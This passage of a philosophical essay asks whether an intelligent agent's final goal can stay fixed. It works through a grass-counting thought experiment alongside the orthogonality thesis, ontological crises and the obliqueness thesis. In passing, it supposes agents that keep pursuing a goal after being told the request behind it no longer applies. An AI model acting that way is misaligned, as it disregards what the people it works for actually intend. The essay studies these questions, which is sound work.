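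Häggström doesn't go that far, since he accepts that the paperclip machine really changes its goal when it obeys the kidnapper. Whether the redescription is fair seems to depend on what the agent was like before the change. If the woman had earlier given up chess because she thought grass was worthier, and often asked friends whether they had found anything worthier still, then she had a measure of worth all along and it belonged in her V. If she had shown no sign of using such a measure before she was moved by what she saw in the hospice, then our only reason to redescribe her goal is to protect the theory.

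Häggström's answer shows that an agent that wants only paperclips, and has no other standard, won't switch to another goal because that goal is worthier. But Lindenfors was in effect asking whether a very intelligent agent could lack every other standard, and Häggström assumes that it could. He admits that his appeal to this assumption has "a bit of circularity to it". We make the same assumption about the grass pill when we say that the pill removes every other want and leaves the counter's intelligence intact.

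### If some goals really are better

Häggström concedes that most of his argument fails if three disputed claims are all true: there are objective moral truths (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, we should expect the paperclip machine to give up its goal, unless making paperclips happens to be what morality requires. R would then contain a standard that came from the moral facts and not from V.

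All three claims have to be true. If there are moral truths that nobody can discover, the counter will never take them into account. If she can discover them but they don't move her, she will know that she ought to visit her sister but will still stay on the lawn. Someone who gave moral realism a 50% chance, and each of the other two claims a 50% chance given the ones before it, should give all three together a 12.5% chance. Häggström is sceptical of the combination but thinks we should give it some probability. He also suspects that Müller and Cannon rely on moral realism without stating it.

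Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that these views can be compared by where an agent's goals could settle if it kept reflecting on them, moving from V to R(V) to R(R(V)) and so on. The orthogonality thesis suggests that they could settle on almost any goal. On the Tall Order, they could settle only on the goal that morality prescribes. They might also never settle, if each round of reflection overturns the one before. Or there might be a moderate number of goals on which they could settle, each attracting agents that start with similar goals. Someone who began by wanting both to count grass and to protect meadows might then end up as a conservationist, even if someone who wanted only to count grass never changed.

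### Making a vague end precise

People change their final goals without settling whether moral realism is true. Philosophers disagree about how far they do this by reasoning. Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate about means and not about ends. Agnes Callard explains that, on his view, a deliberator derives an action from a fixed end, much as a geometer works out how to construct a square inside a circle. Cammack adds, in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, that Aristotle thinks our ends come from nature and are not in our power, but that we can still reflect on them in other ways. The counter's end came from a pill, but she deliberates about how to achieve it much as Aristotle describes.

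Aurel Kolnai took the opposite view in his essay *Deliberation Is of Ends*. According to *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, he held that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. When the counter works out that a wire grid will speed up her counting, she is reasoning about grids and lawns, and someone who didn't care about the count could reach the same conclusion. If Kolnai is right, she reasons only about facts and never practically, but this doesn't give her a way to question her end.

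Richardson (1994) argues that we can determine even our final ends rationally, and one of his methods is to make vague ends specific enough to act on. Suppose a woman wants to do something for her town but can't start until she decides what. She rules out a night shelter because she wants to be at home in the evenings, and a choir because she can't sing. She settles on running a library on Saturdays, the version of her end that best fits everything else she wants. Running the library is now what doing something for the town consists of for her, rather than a means to some separate result. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), his doctoral dissertation, applies this method to ends that people value solely for their own sake.

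The counter can do little with this method. Her goal is vague in a few places, so she may have to decide whether seedlings count, or whether she can count the same blade again next summer. But whatever satisfies a more specific version of a goal also satisfies the original, so she will still be counting grass however specific she makes it. She also has no other ends to help her choose between versions.

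### Looking for something to live for

In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) shows how someone could choose a new final goal using only ordinary reasoning about means. Kate, a teenager, wants to settle on a career but has no idea which. She decides to become a surgeon, and pursues surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her aim of settling on a career a "maieutic" end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have other ends. She chose surgery because she wanted a career, but this need not be why she wants to operate on people at forty, since by then she already has one.

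Kate judges only by the goals she has as a teenager, yet she ends up with different ones. So V may be unstable even if R contains only V, as long as one goal in V is to acquire new goals. Schmidtz suggests that people have a very general goal of this kind, which is to find something to live for. He thinks it could grow out of the wish to survive, because that wish tends to weaken in people who have nothing to live for. It could also grow out of a wish to be happy or avoid boredom.

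People can also compare the ends they might choose. Kate loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it will never satisfy her wish to be good at what she does. Schmidtz also thinks we can criticise a chess grandmaster's choices even if he is completely satisfied with his life. Chess may seem supremely important to him partly because he is losing the capacity to find anything else important. He may therefore have less to live for than he could have had, and if he ever tires of chess he will have nothing.

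We could make the same criticism of the counter, but it wouldn't give her a reason to change. The grand master might take it seriously if he still wanted more to live for. The counter doesn't want more to live for, and she would expect new ends to take time away from counting. She wants to stay alive only to count more grass, so that desire gives her no reason to look for anything else. Schmidtz doesn't claim his argument works for everyone, because it needs a starting desire that gives a person a reason to look for new ends.

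### Learning what matters

Sometimes a person wants to care about something before she can see what is good about it. In *Aspiration* (2018), Callard discusses a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to learn to love classical music. The student can't yet hear what a music lover hears, and may have to promise herself chocolate to stay awake through a symphony. But she isn't taking the class for the chocolate, and she knows she doesn't yet properly understand why the music is worth loving. Callard thinks she is acting on a genuine reason, but will fully grasp it only when she has changed.

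Callard's student already suspects that she is missing something. A friend could invite the grass counter to a concert, but the counter would go only if it helped her count more grass. Even if she noticed that the people around her were hearing something she couldn't, she wouldn't want to hear it too.

Experience can also change people who aren't trying to change. In *Practical Induction* (1997), Elijah Millgram argues that we learn from experience what matters, much as we learn facts. Someone might take a job for the salary, find that she most enjoys training the apprentices, and conclude, partly on the evidence of her enjoyment, that teaching is worth doing for its own sake.

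Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, explains why people need to be able to change in this way. People specialise in one role after another, and sometimes have to leave a role because the world has changed in a way nobody could have planned for. He imagines a Jewish philosophy professor in 1930s Germany whose policies are to trust his old supervisor, ignore outlandish rumours and keep politics out of career decisions. His supervisor tells him that things are bound to get better. If the professor judges the situation only by these policies, he will find little reason to leave.

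Millgram criticises the view, which he takes from Michael Bratman's work, that an agent's long-term policies determine what counts as a reason for her and include approval of themselves. Such a set of policies is a fixed point of R. Millgram objects that, on this view, someone who was wrong "all the way down" about what matters could never properly face up to the mistake.

The professor's case is a good argument against relying only on the policies we already have. But he also wants to live, and he can see that his policies may get him killed. If a disease killed every lawn in the country, the grass counter would move abroad or plant new grass. She would have learned something about where to find grass, but nothing that made her doubt it was worth counting. If she enjoyed an afternoon of teaching, she would treat the enjoyment as evidence about what to pursue only if her R required it. Otherwise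 the enjoyment would matter to her only for its effect on her counting, for example if she counted faster after a pleasant afternoon.

Feelings would matter more if they were part of wanting something. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, proposes roughly that something is dear to a person if fully picturing it would please her. Suppose a man has saved for years to retire early, but when he properly imagines an ordinary morning of retirement for the first time, he feels only dread. On Fehige's view, he may have discovered that retirement was never dear to him.

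The counter could try the same thing by picturing a park in which she had counted every blade. If the thought gave her no pleasure, and the thought of leaving the park uncounted didn't bother her, Fehige's view would imply that she didn't really want to count it. If the thought delighted her, the pill might still be a problem, because he mentions a drug that makes someone enthusiastic as a possible counterexample to his proposal. He suggests handling many such cases by asking how the person would feel in a cool hour, when she was sober. But the grass pill never wears off, so we would have to decide whether the counter is always sober or never sober.

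### A pill that leaves something behind

The full-strength pill gives the counter one precise goal and no other wants, so none of these ways of reasoning about ends is likely to change it. A slightly weaker pill might leave her with a faint dislike of boredom. She would never give up an hour of counting because of it, but when it rained too hard to count, she would have a reason to find something else to do. Suppose she took up chess. Like Kate with surgery, she might come to want to play it for its own sake. She would then have two final goals, and if a chess tournament fell on a dry day, she would have to decide which mattered more to her.

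She might still choose to count grass, but she would now be weighing it against something else she wanted for its own sake, and she might do so again at the next tournament. If she saw this coming, she would have a reason to spend rainy days on something she was unlikely to grow fond of, such as sorting her string.

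## Does a fixed goal keep its meaning as the agent learns?

The counter can sort string on rainy days to avoid growing fond of chess, but she can't avoid learning about grass, because she needs to know about it to count well. Even if what she learns gives her no reason to want anything else, it can leave her unsure what she wants, since her goal of counting as many blades of grass as possible depends on what a blade of grass is. Even if she always keeps her goal on reflection, so that R(V) = V, the meaning of V could change.

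### What counts as a blade?

When she swallowed the pill, the counter pictured a lawn as many separate plants with one blade each. A botanist then tells her that a blade is part of a leaf, which starts as a few cells inside a shoot and grows so gradually that there is no exact moment when a new blade appears. Each shoot carries several leaves, and shoots that look like separate plants often grow from one connected system of roots and underground stems. Later an engineer shows her a computer model of a lawn whose billion blades grow and bend in the wind.

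She now has to make some choices:

- Does a new leaf count when it is a millimetre long, when it first shows above the shoot, or when it has fully opened?
- If a patch has 1,200 leaves on 400 shoots, all belonging to one plant, should she write down 1,200, 400 or 1?
- Do simulated blades count? If they do, is she counting them when she runs a program that adds them up?

Her original goal is compatible with every answer. She could keep touching each leaf and adding one, as she always has. Or she could reason like a birdwatcher who discovers that he has been seeing the same heron from two windows and corrects his total, because he wanted to count birds, not sightings. She may likewise have counted one plant 1,200 times. Whether she should correct her total depends on whether she wanted to count leaves or plants, and she had no reason to distinguish them before she met the botanist. Ordinary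 counting standards don't help much either, because nobody has a settled practice for simulated lawns.

Deciding whether simulated blades count could change her life far more than deciding whether seedlings do. If simulated blades count, she should sell her string and buy a computer.

Wei Dai thinks people have gaps like this even before they learn anything new. In *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, he describes our apparent utility function as only partly defined, so for some situations we can only say "I don't know". The counter might never have decided whether a torn blade counts as one or two.

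### Translating a goal into a new model

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this kind of problem an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists. If the agent assigns utilities to states of that model and then adopts a better model, it can't make plans until it has translated those utilities into the new model. De Blanc's example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model, which may not include atoms at all, it is no longer obvious which states the agent should want.

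An agent could avoid the crisis by caring only about its own sensory data, as AIXI does, because the possible data stay the same whatever it learns. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an agent care about what it does to the world, and a goal about sensory data wouldn't suit the counter either.

His own method is to translate backwards. Let U be the agent's utility function over the states of its old model. He looks for a map φ that takes each state x of the new model to a state of the old one, and sets

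U′(x) = U(φ(x))

The map can be uncertain and spread a new state over several old ones. The agent then averages their utilities.

To find φ, de Blanc also constructs a map back from the old model to the new one, and tests how well the two maps preserve each model's predictions. He takes a state of the new model, translates it into the old one, uses the old model to predict what would happen if the agent moved left, and translates the prediction back. If the maps are good, the result is close to what the new model predicts directly. He does the same in the other direction, and also compares the observations each model predicts. A program then searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

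He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. The best map from ten runs matched the ends of the two corridors and split the middle cell of the new corridor almost equally between the two middle cells of the old one. The fourth column below gives the result for a different goal, which assigned the four old cells utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

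| New cell | Old cell | Utility if only the right end matters | Utility if each old step right added 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

For the original goal, the answer is what most people would expect. For the other goal, the agent used to gain 1 from every step, but now gains 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. It might have preferred four equal steps of 0.75, but its old utilities don't determine whether it would have.

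Thomas Colthurst (2013) made a similar objection. He imagines a robot that wants to reach the far end of a line with positions 0 to 9, then finds that the line runs from 0 to 99. If φ rounds each new position down to an old one, positions 40 to 49 are all worth 4, and the robot gains nothing by moving from 40 to 49. A commenter replied that the jumps in value between blocks of ten can disappear because φ gives probabilities, which can change smoothly. That's right, but the corridor shows that averaging can still give uneven steps. Colthurst concludes that the robot also needs "meta-preferences" about how to extend its goal, such as a preference for smooth or simple utility functions. The grass pill didn't give the counter any meta-preferences.

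De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same. His program also found several maps that it couldn't improve by small changes, so an agent that searched less thoroughly might end up with a different translation of its goal. The corridor is also an easy case. *Ontological Crises* (2018) points out that writers usually choose examples in which it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis.

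The simulated lawn is a harder case. If the counter walks through it in a headset, it looks and responds like a real lawn. Her old model had one category for real lawns and another for illusions, and de Blanc's method might split the simulation between them, as it split the middle cell. She would then value a simulated blade of grass half as much as a real one. But the method would get that figure by comparing predictions, and she may feel that how well a simulation imitates grass has nothing to do with whether it is grass.

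*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) shows when a concept is certain to translate from one agent to another. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two separate parts of a gas but explain them by different hidden quantities. Each agent's quantity must account for everything that connects the two parts, so that once you know it, learning about one part doesn't help you predict the other. Alice can be certain of calculating her quantity from Bob's, whatever Bob uses, only if she could also calculate hers from either part alone. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium meets both conditions. Even if Bob has never heard of temperature, his quantity must contain enough information to calculate it.

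The species of grass in a uniform lawn may roughly meet these conditions too, since any handful is enough to identify it. The number of blades doesn't meet them, because half a lawn isn't enough to work out the exact number in the whole. The counter's total might still carry over to a better theory of plants, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Some goals may not correspond to anything in the world as the agent comes to understand it. *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises* (2016) argues that some utility functions don't coherently map onto the physics of our universe, and that minds with such functions would not work as minds at all. Suppose the pill had made someone want only to count the fairies that live in the grass. She would never count one, but she could still plan a very intelligent search. Her case shows that a permanent goal can be impossible to achieve, but not that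 a mind with such a goal would fail to work.

### Neither independent nor tied together

Jessica Taylor, who defended part of Land's argument about the intelligence pill, thinks that changes of ontology connect an agent's values to its intelligence. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), she rejects Arbital's strong form of the orthogonality thesis, on which an arbitrary goal adds no extra difficulty of its own. She also rejects "diagonality", the view that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. On her view, the counter's goal would tend to change as the counter became more intelligent, but it wouldn't become the same as everyone else's.

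She argues that more intelligent agents adopt more realistic ontologies, and that it is most natural to specify a utility function in terms of some ontology. She thinks paperclips matter most to agents of roughly human intelligence and are a less natural category for more intelligent ones. A mouse has no idea what a paperclip is, and an agent that thinks about the world as quantum fields might find it odd to single paperclips out.

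Taylor also argues that we can't cleanly separate what an agent values from what it believes. Suppose one grass counter is certain that simulated blades aren't grass, but cares about them half as much as she does about grass. Another cares only about grass, but thinks there is a 50% chance that simulated blades are grass. Both prefer a park with 600 blades to a simulation with 1,000, but would prefer the simulation if the park had only 400. Taylor shows that we can always exchange probability for utility in this way without changing what an agent chooses. Since intelligence changes beliefs, she thinks it probably changes values too, though she doesn't consider this her strongest argument.

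More evidence may not help us tell the two women apart. Only the second would lose interest in simulated blades if someone proved they aren't grass, but both already know how the computer works, and it is hard to say what the proof would consist of. The distinction between belief and value is much less clear when a counter wonders what grass is than when she wonders whether a field has been mown, where it is clear.

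Taylor compares values to the probabilities in logical induction, an algorithm that estimates how likely mathematical statements are to be true before it can prove them. Some statements can never be proved or refuted, and the algorithm could settle on almost any probability for them, so reasoning doesn't force a single answer. But the algorithm keeps adjusting these probabilities to fit its other estimates, so reasoning still affects them.

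Taylor's case depends heavily on there being no satisfactory way to translate an old goal. She has looked at the problem for a while without finding one, but a critic in the discussion of her post called that very weak evidence that none exists. She replied that new theories in physics don't simply add detail to old ones, so a translation has to distort something. An agent could choose the translation that distorts least, but she thinks how to measure distortion is more like a preference than a requirement of reason. Colthurst's robot has the same difficulty.

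Another commenter objected that a very intelligent agent could still have any coherent goal defined over an ontology that closely matches reality. This seems right and is enough for Bostrom's thesis, but it doesn't help the counter, whose goal is defined in terms of the ideas she happened to have when she swallowed the pill.

Nobody has measured how strongly intelligence affects values. Taylor guesses that the two are "3 degrees off", or almost diagonal, but admits that she doesn't know what question she is answering. One of her readers guesses 60 degrees.

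### Do fixed goals dissolve?

*The Collapse of Fixed Goals* (2025) goes further than Taylor and claims that a permanently fixed goal makes no sense for an agent that reflects. It is an unsigned essay in a self-published series, with no experiments or formal model. An agent can't pursue a goal without deciding what the goal refers to, when it applies and what counts as success. These decisions depend on the agent's picture of the world, so the essay argues that the goal's meaning changes when that picture changes.

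The first two steps are plausible, but the last doesn't follow. A child who learns that the Sun is a star comes to think of it very differently, but when she says she wants to play in the sun, she still wants what she wanted before. When we learn more about something, we are often still thinking about the same thing, only more accurately.

The essay also says that a machine that can understand why someone asked it to make paperclips will understand when the request no longer applies. That may be true, but the machine could understand that the request no longer applies and not care. Suppose the pill's inventor wanted a cheap survey of the city's lawns and told the counter that the survey was finished. She would understand him and go on counting, because she wants the grass counted and never wanted to help with his survey.

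*The Collapse of Fixed Goals* says that an agent can't reinterpret its goal however it likes. A machine that decided "paperclips" meant anything it found interesting would be deceiving itself, and would reason worse as a result. But this limits how far goals can drift, so it's harder to see why they must dissolve. The essay claims that harmful goals in particular will dissolve, but gives no good reason to expect this. Caligula could learn everything about how nerves carry pain and use that knowledge to torture people more efficiently. The essay's postscript even allows that orthogonality survives "as a statement about abstract possibility".

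### Wants that direct attention

In the preprint *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen (2026) gives a more substantial reason to doubt that values and intelligence can vary independently. He argues from biology and existing theory, mostly about organisms and language models. In organisms, he says, knowledge and values evolved together. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is avoiding something unpleasant and also, in effect, predicting that the berry may be poisonous. Such responses direct its attention to the parts of its surroundings that matter.

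Heylighen argues that an agent which judged everything by one utility function, with no other values to narrow its search, could never finish working out what to do. He gives the example of chess, where 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns make about 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible games. The real world has no such limits on the number of moves or turns.

But an agent with one final goal can learn what is worth considering. Chess programs beat the best human players without examining every possible game, because they estimate which positions are likely to lead to a win. The counter can similarly learn to watch for mowers and ignore the colour of the park benches. Heylighen would answer that such shortcuts work in a narrow field like chess and don't carry over easily to the open world. He may be right that this makes single-minded agents hard to build, but that doesn't show they are impossible. He also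 argues that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, but even if they do, it doesn't follow that no other system could have only one value.

His argument raises another problem for the pill, which was supposed to leave the counter's intelligence unchanged. If disgust, fear and curiosity also help people notice what matters, removing them might make her less intelligent. She would have to remember to smell the milk, then work out from the smell that drinking it could stop her counting for two days. To preserve her intelligence, the pill would have to keep these reactions as quick warnings that she no longer cares about for their own sake, and nobody knows whether a human brain could work like that.

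### Permanent without being exact

The best reply to all these worries is that reinterpreting a goal may hardly change what an agent does. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Dai says that people who learn new physics mostly keep their old values and picture of the world, and use the new formulas only in limited circumstances. For example, someone who learns that a table is mostly empty space still puts her cup on it.

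Suppose the park has 1.2 million leaves on 400,000 shoots, and the cricket ground has 900,000 leaves on 300,000 shoots. The counter should start with the park whether she counts leaves or shoots. The choice between them affects where she starts only if she also hears of a churchyard with a million leaves on 500,000 shoots, which comes second by leaves and first by shoots. She might go for years without meeting such a case, still getting up at five to count and marking her place with string.

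Ordinary commitments can also last for life without being exact. A woman who gave up meat at twenty and never ate it again has kept a permanent commitment, even if she never decided whether it covered oysters or lab-grown meat.

This reply is weaker for a very capable agent that wants as much as possible of something, because the more an agent can do, the more likely it is to find cases that its original goal didn't settle. For a woman with a ball of string, the choice of definition will rarely matter much. But an agent that could breed new plants or fill warehouses with computers would look for whatever gave the highest total, and its best plan would be very different depending on whether simulated blades count.

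The pill's inventor could try to prevent this by making the counter judge everything by her picture of the world on the day she took the pill. She would still have to decide which part of that picture a simulated lawn corresponds to, so he would also have to fix a rule for translating new discoveries into old terms. Or she could protect her goal by refusing to learn any botany, but then she might never find out which lawns have the most grass.

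I think this makes the idea of a permanently fixed goal incomplete rather than incoherent. It still needs a way of describing the world and a rule for extending that description to new discoveries. For much of what a grass counter does, people agree on these so completely that we needn't mention them. But suppose two women take the same pill, and twenty years later one is counting grass in the park while the other is running simulated lawns in a warehouse. Each says she has kept her goal and the other has abandoned hers. If the pill gave them no rule about simulations, there may be no fact about which of them is right.
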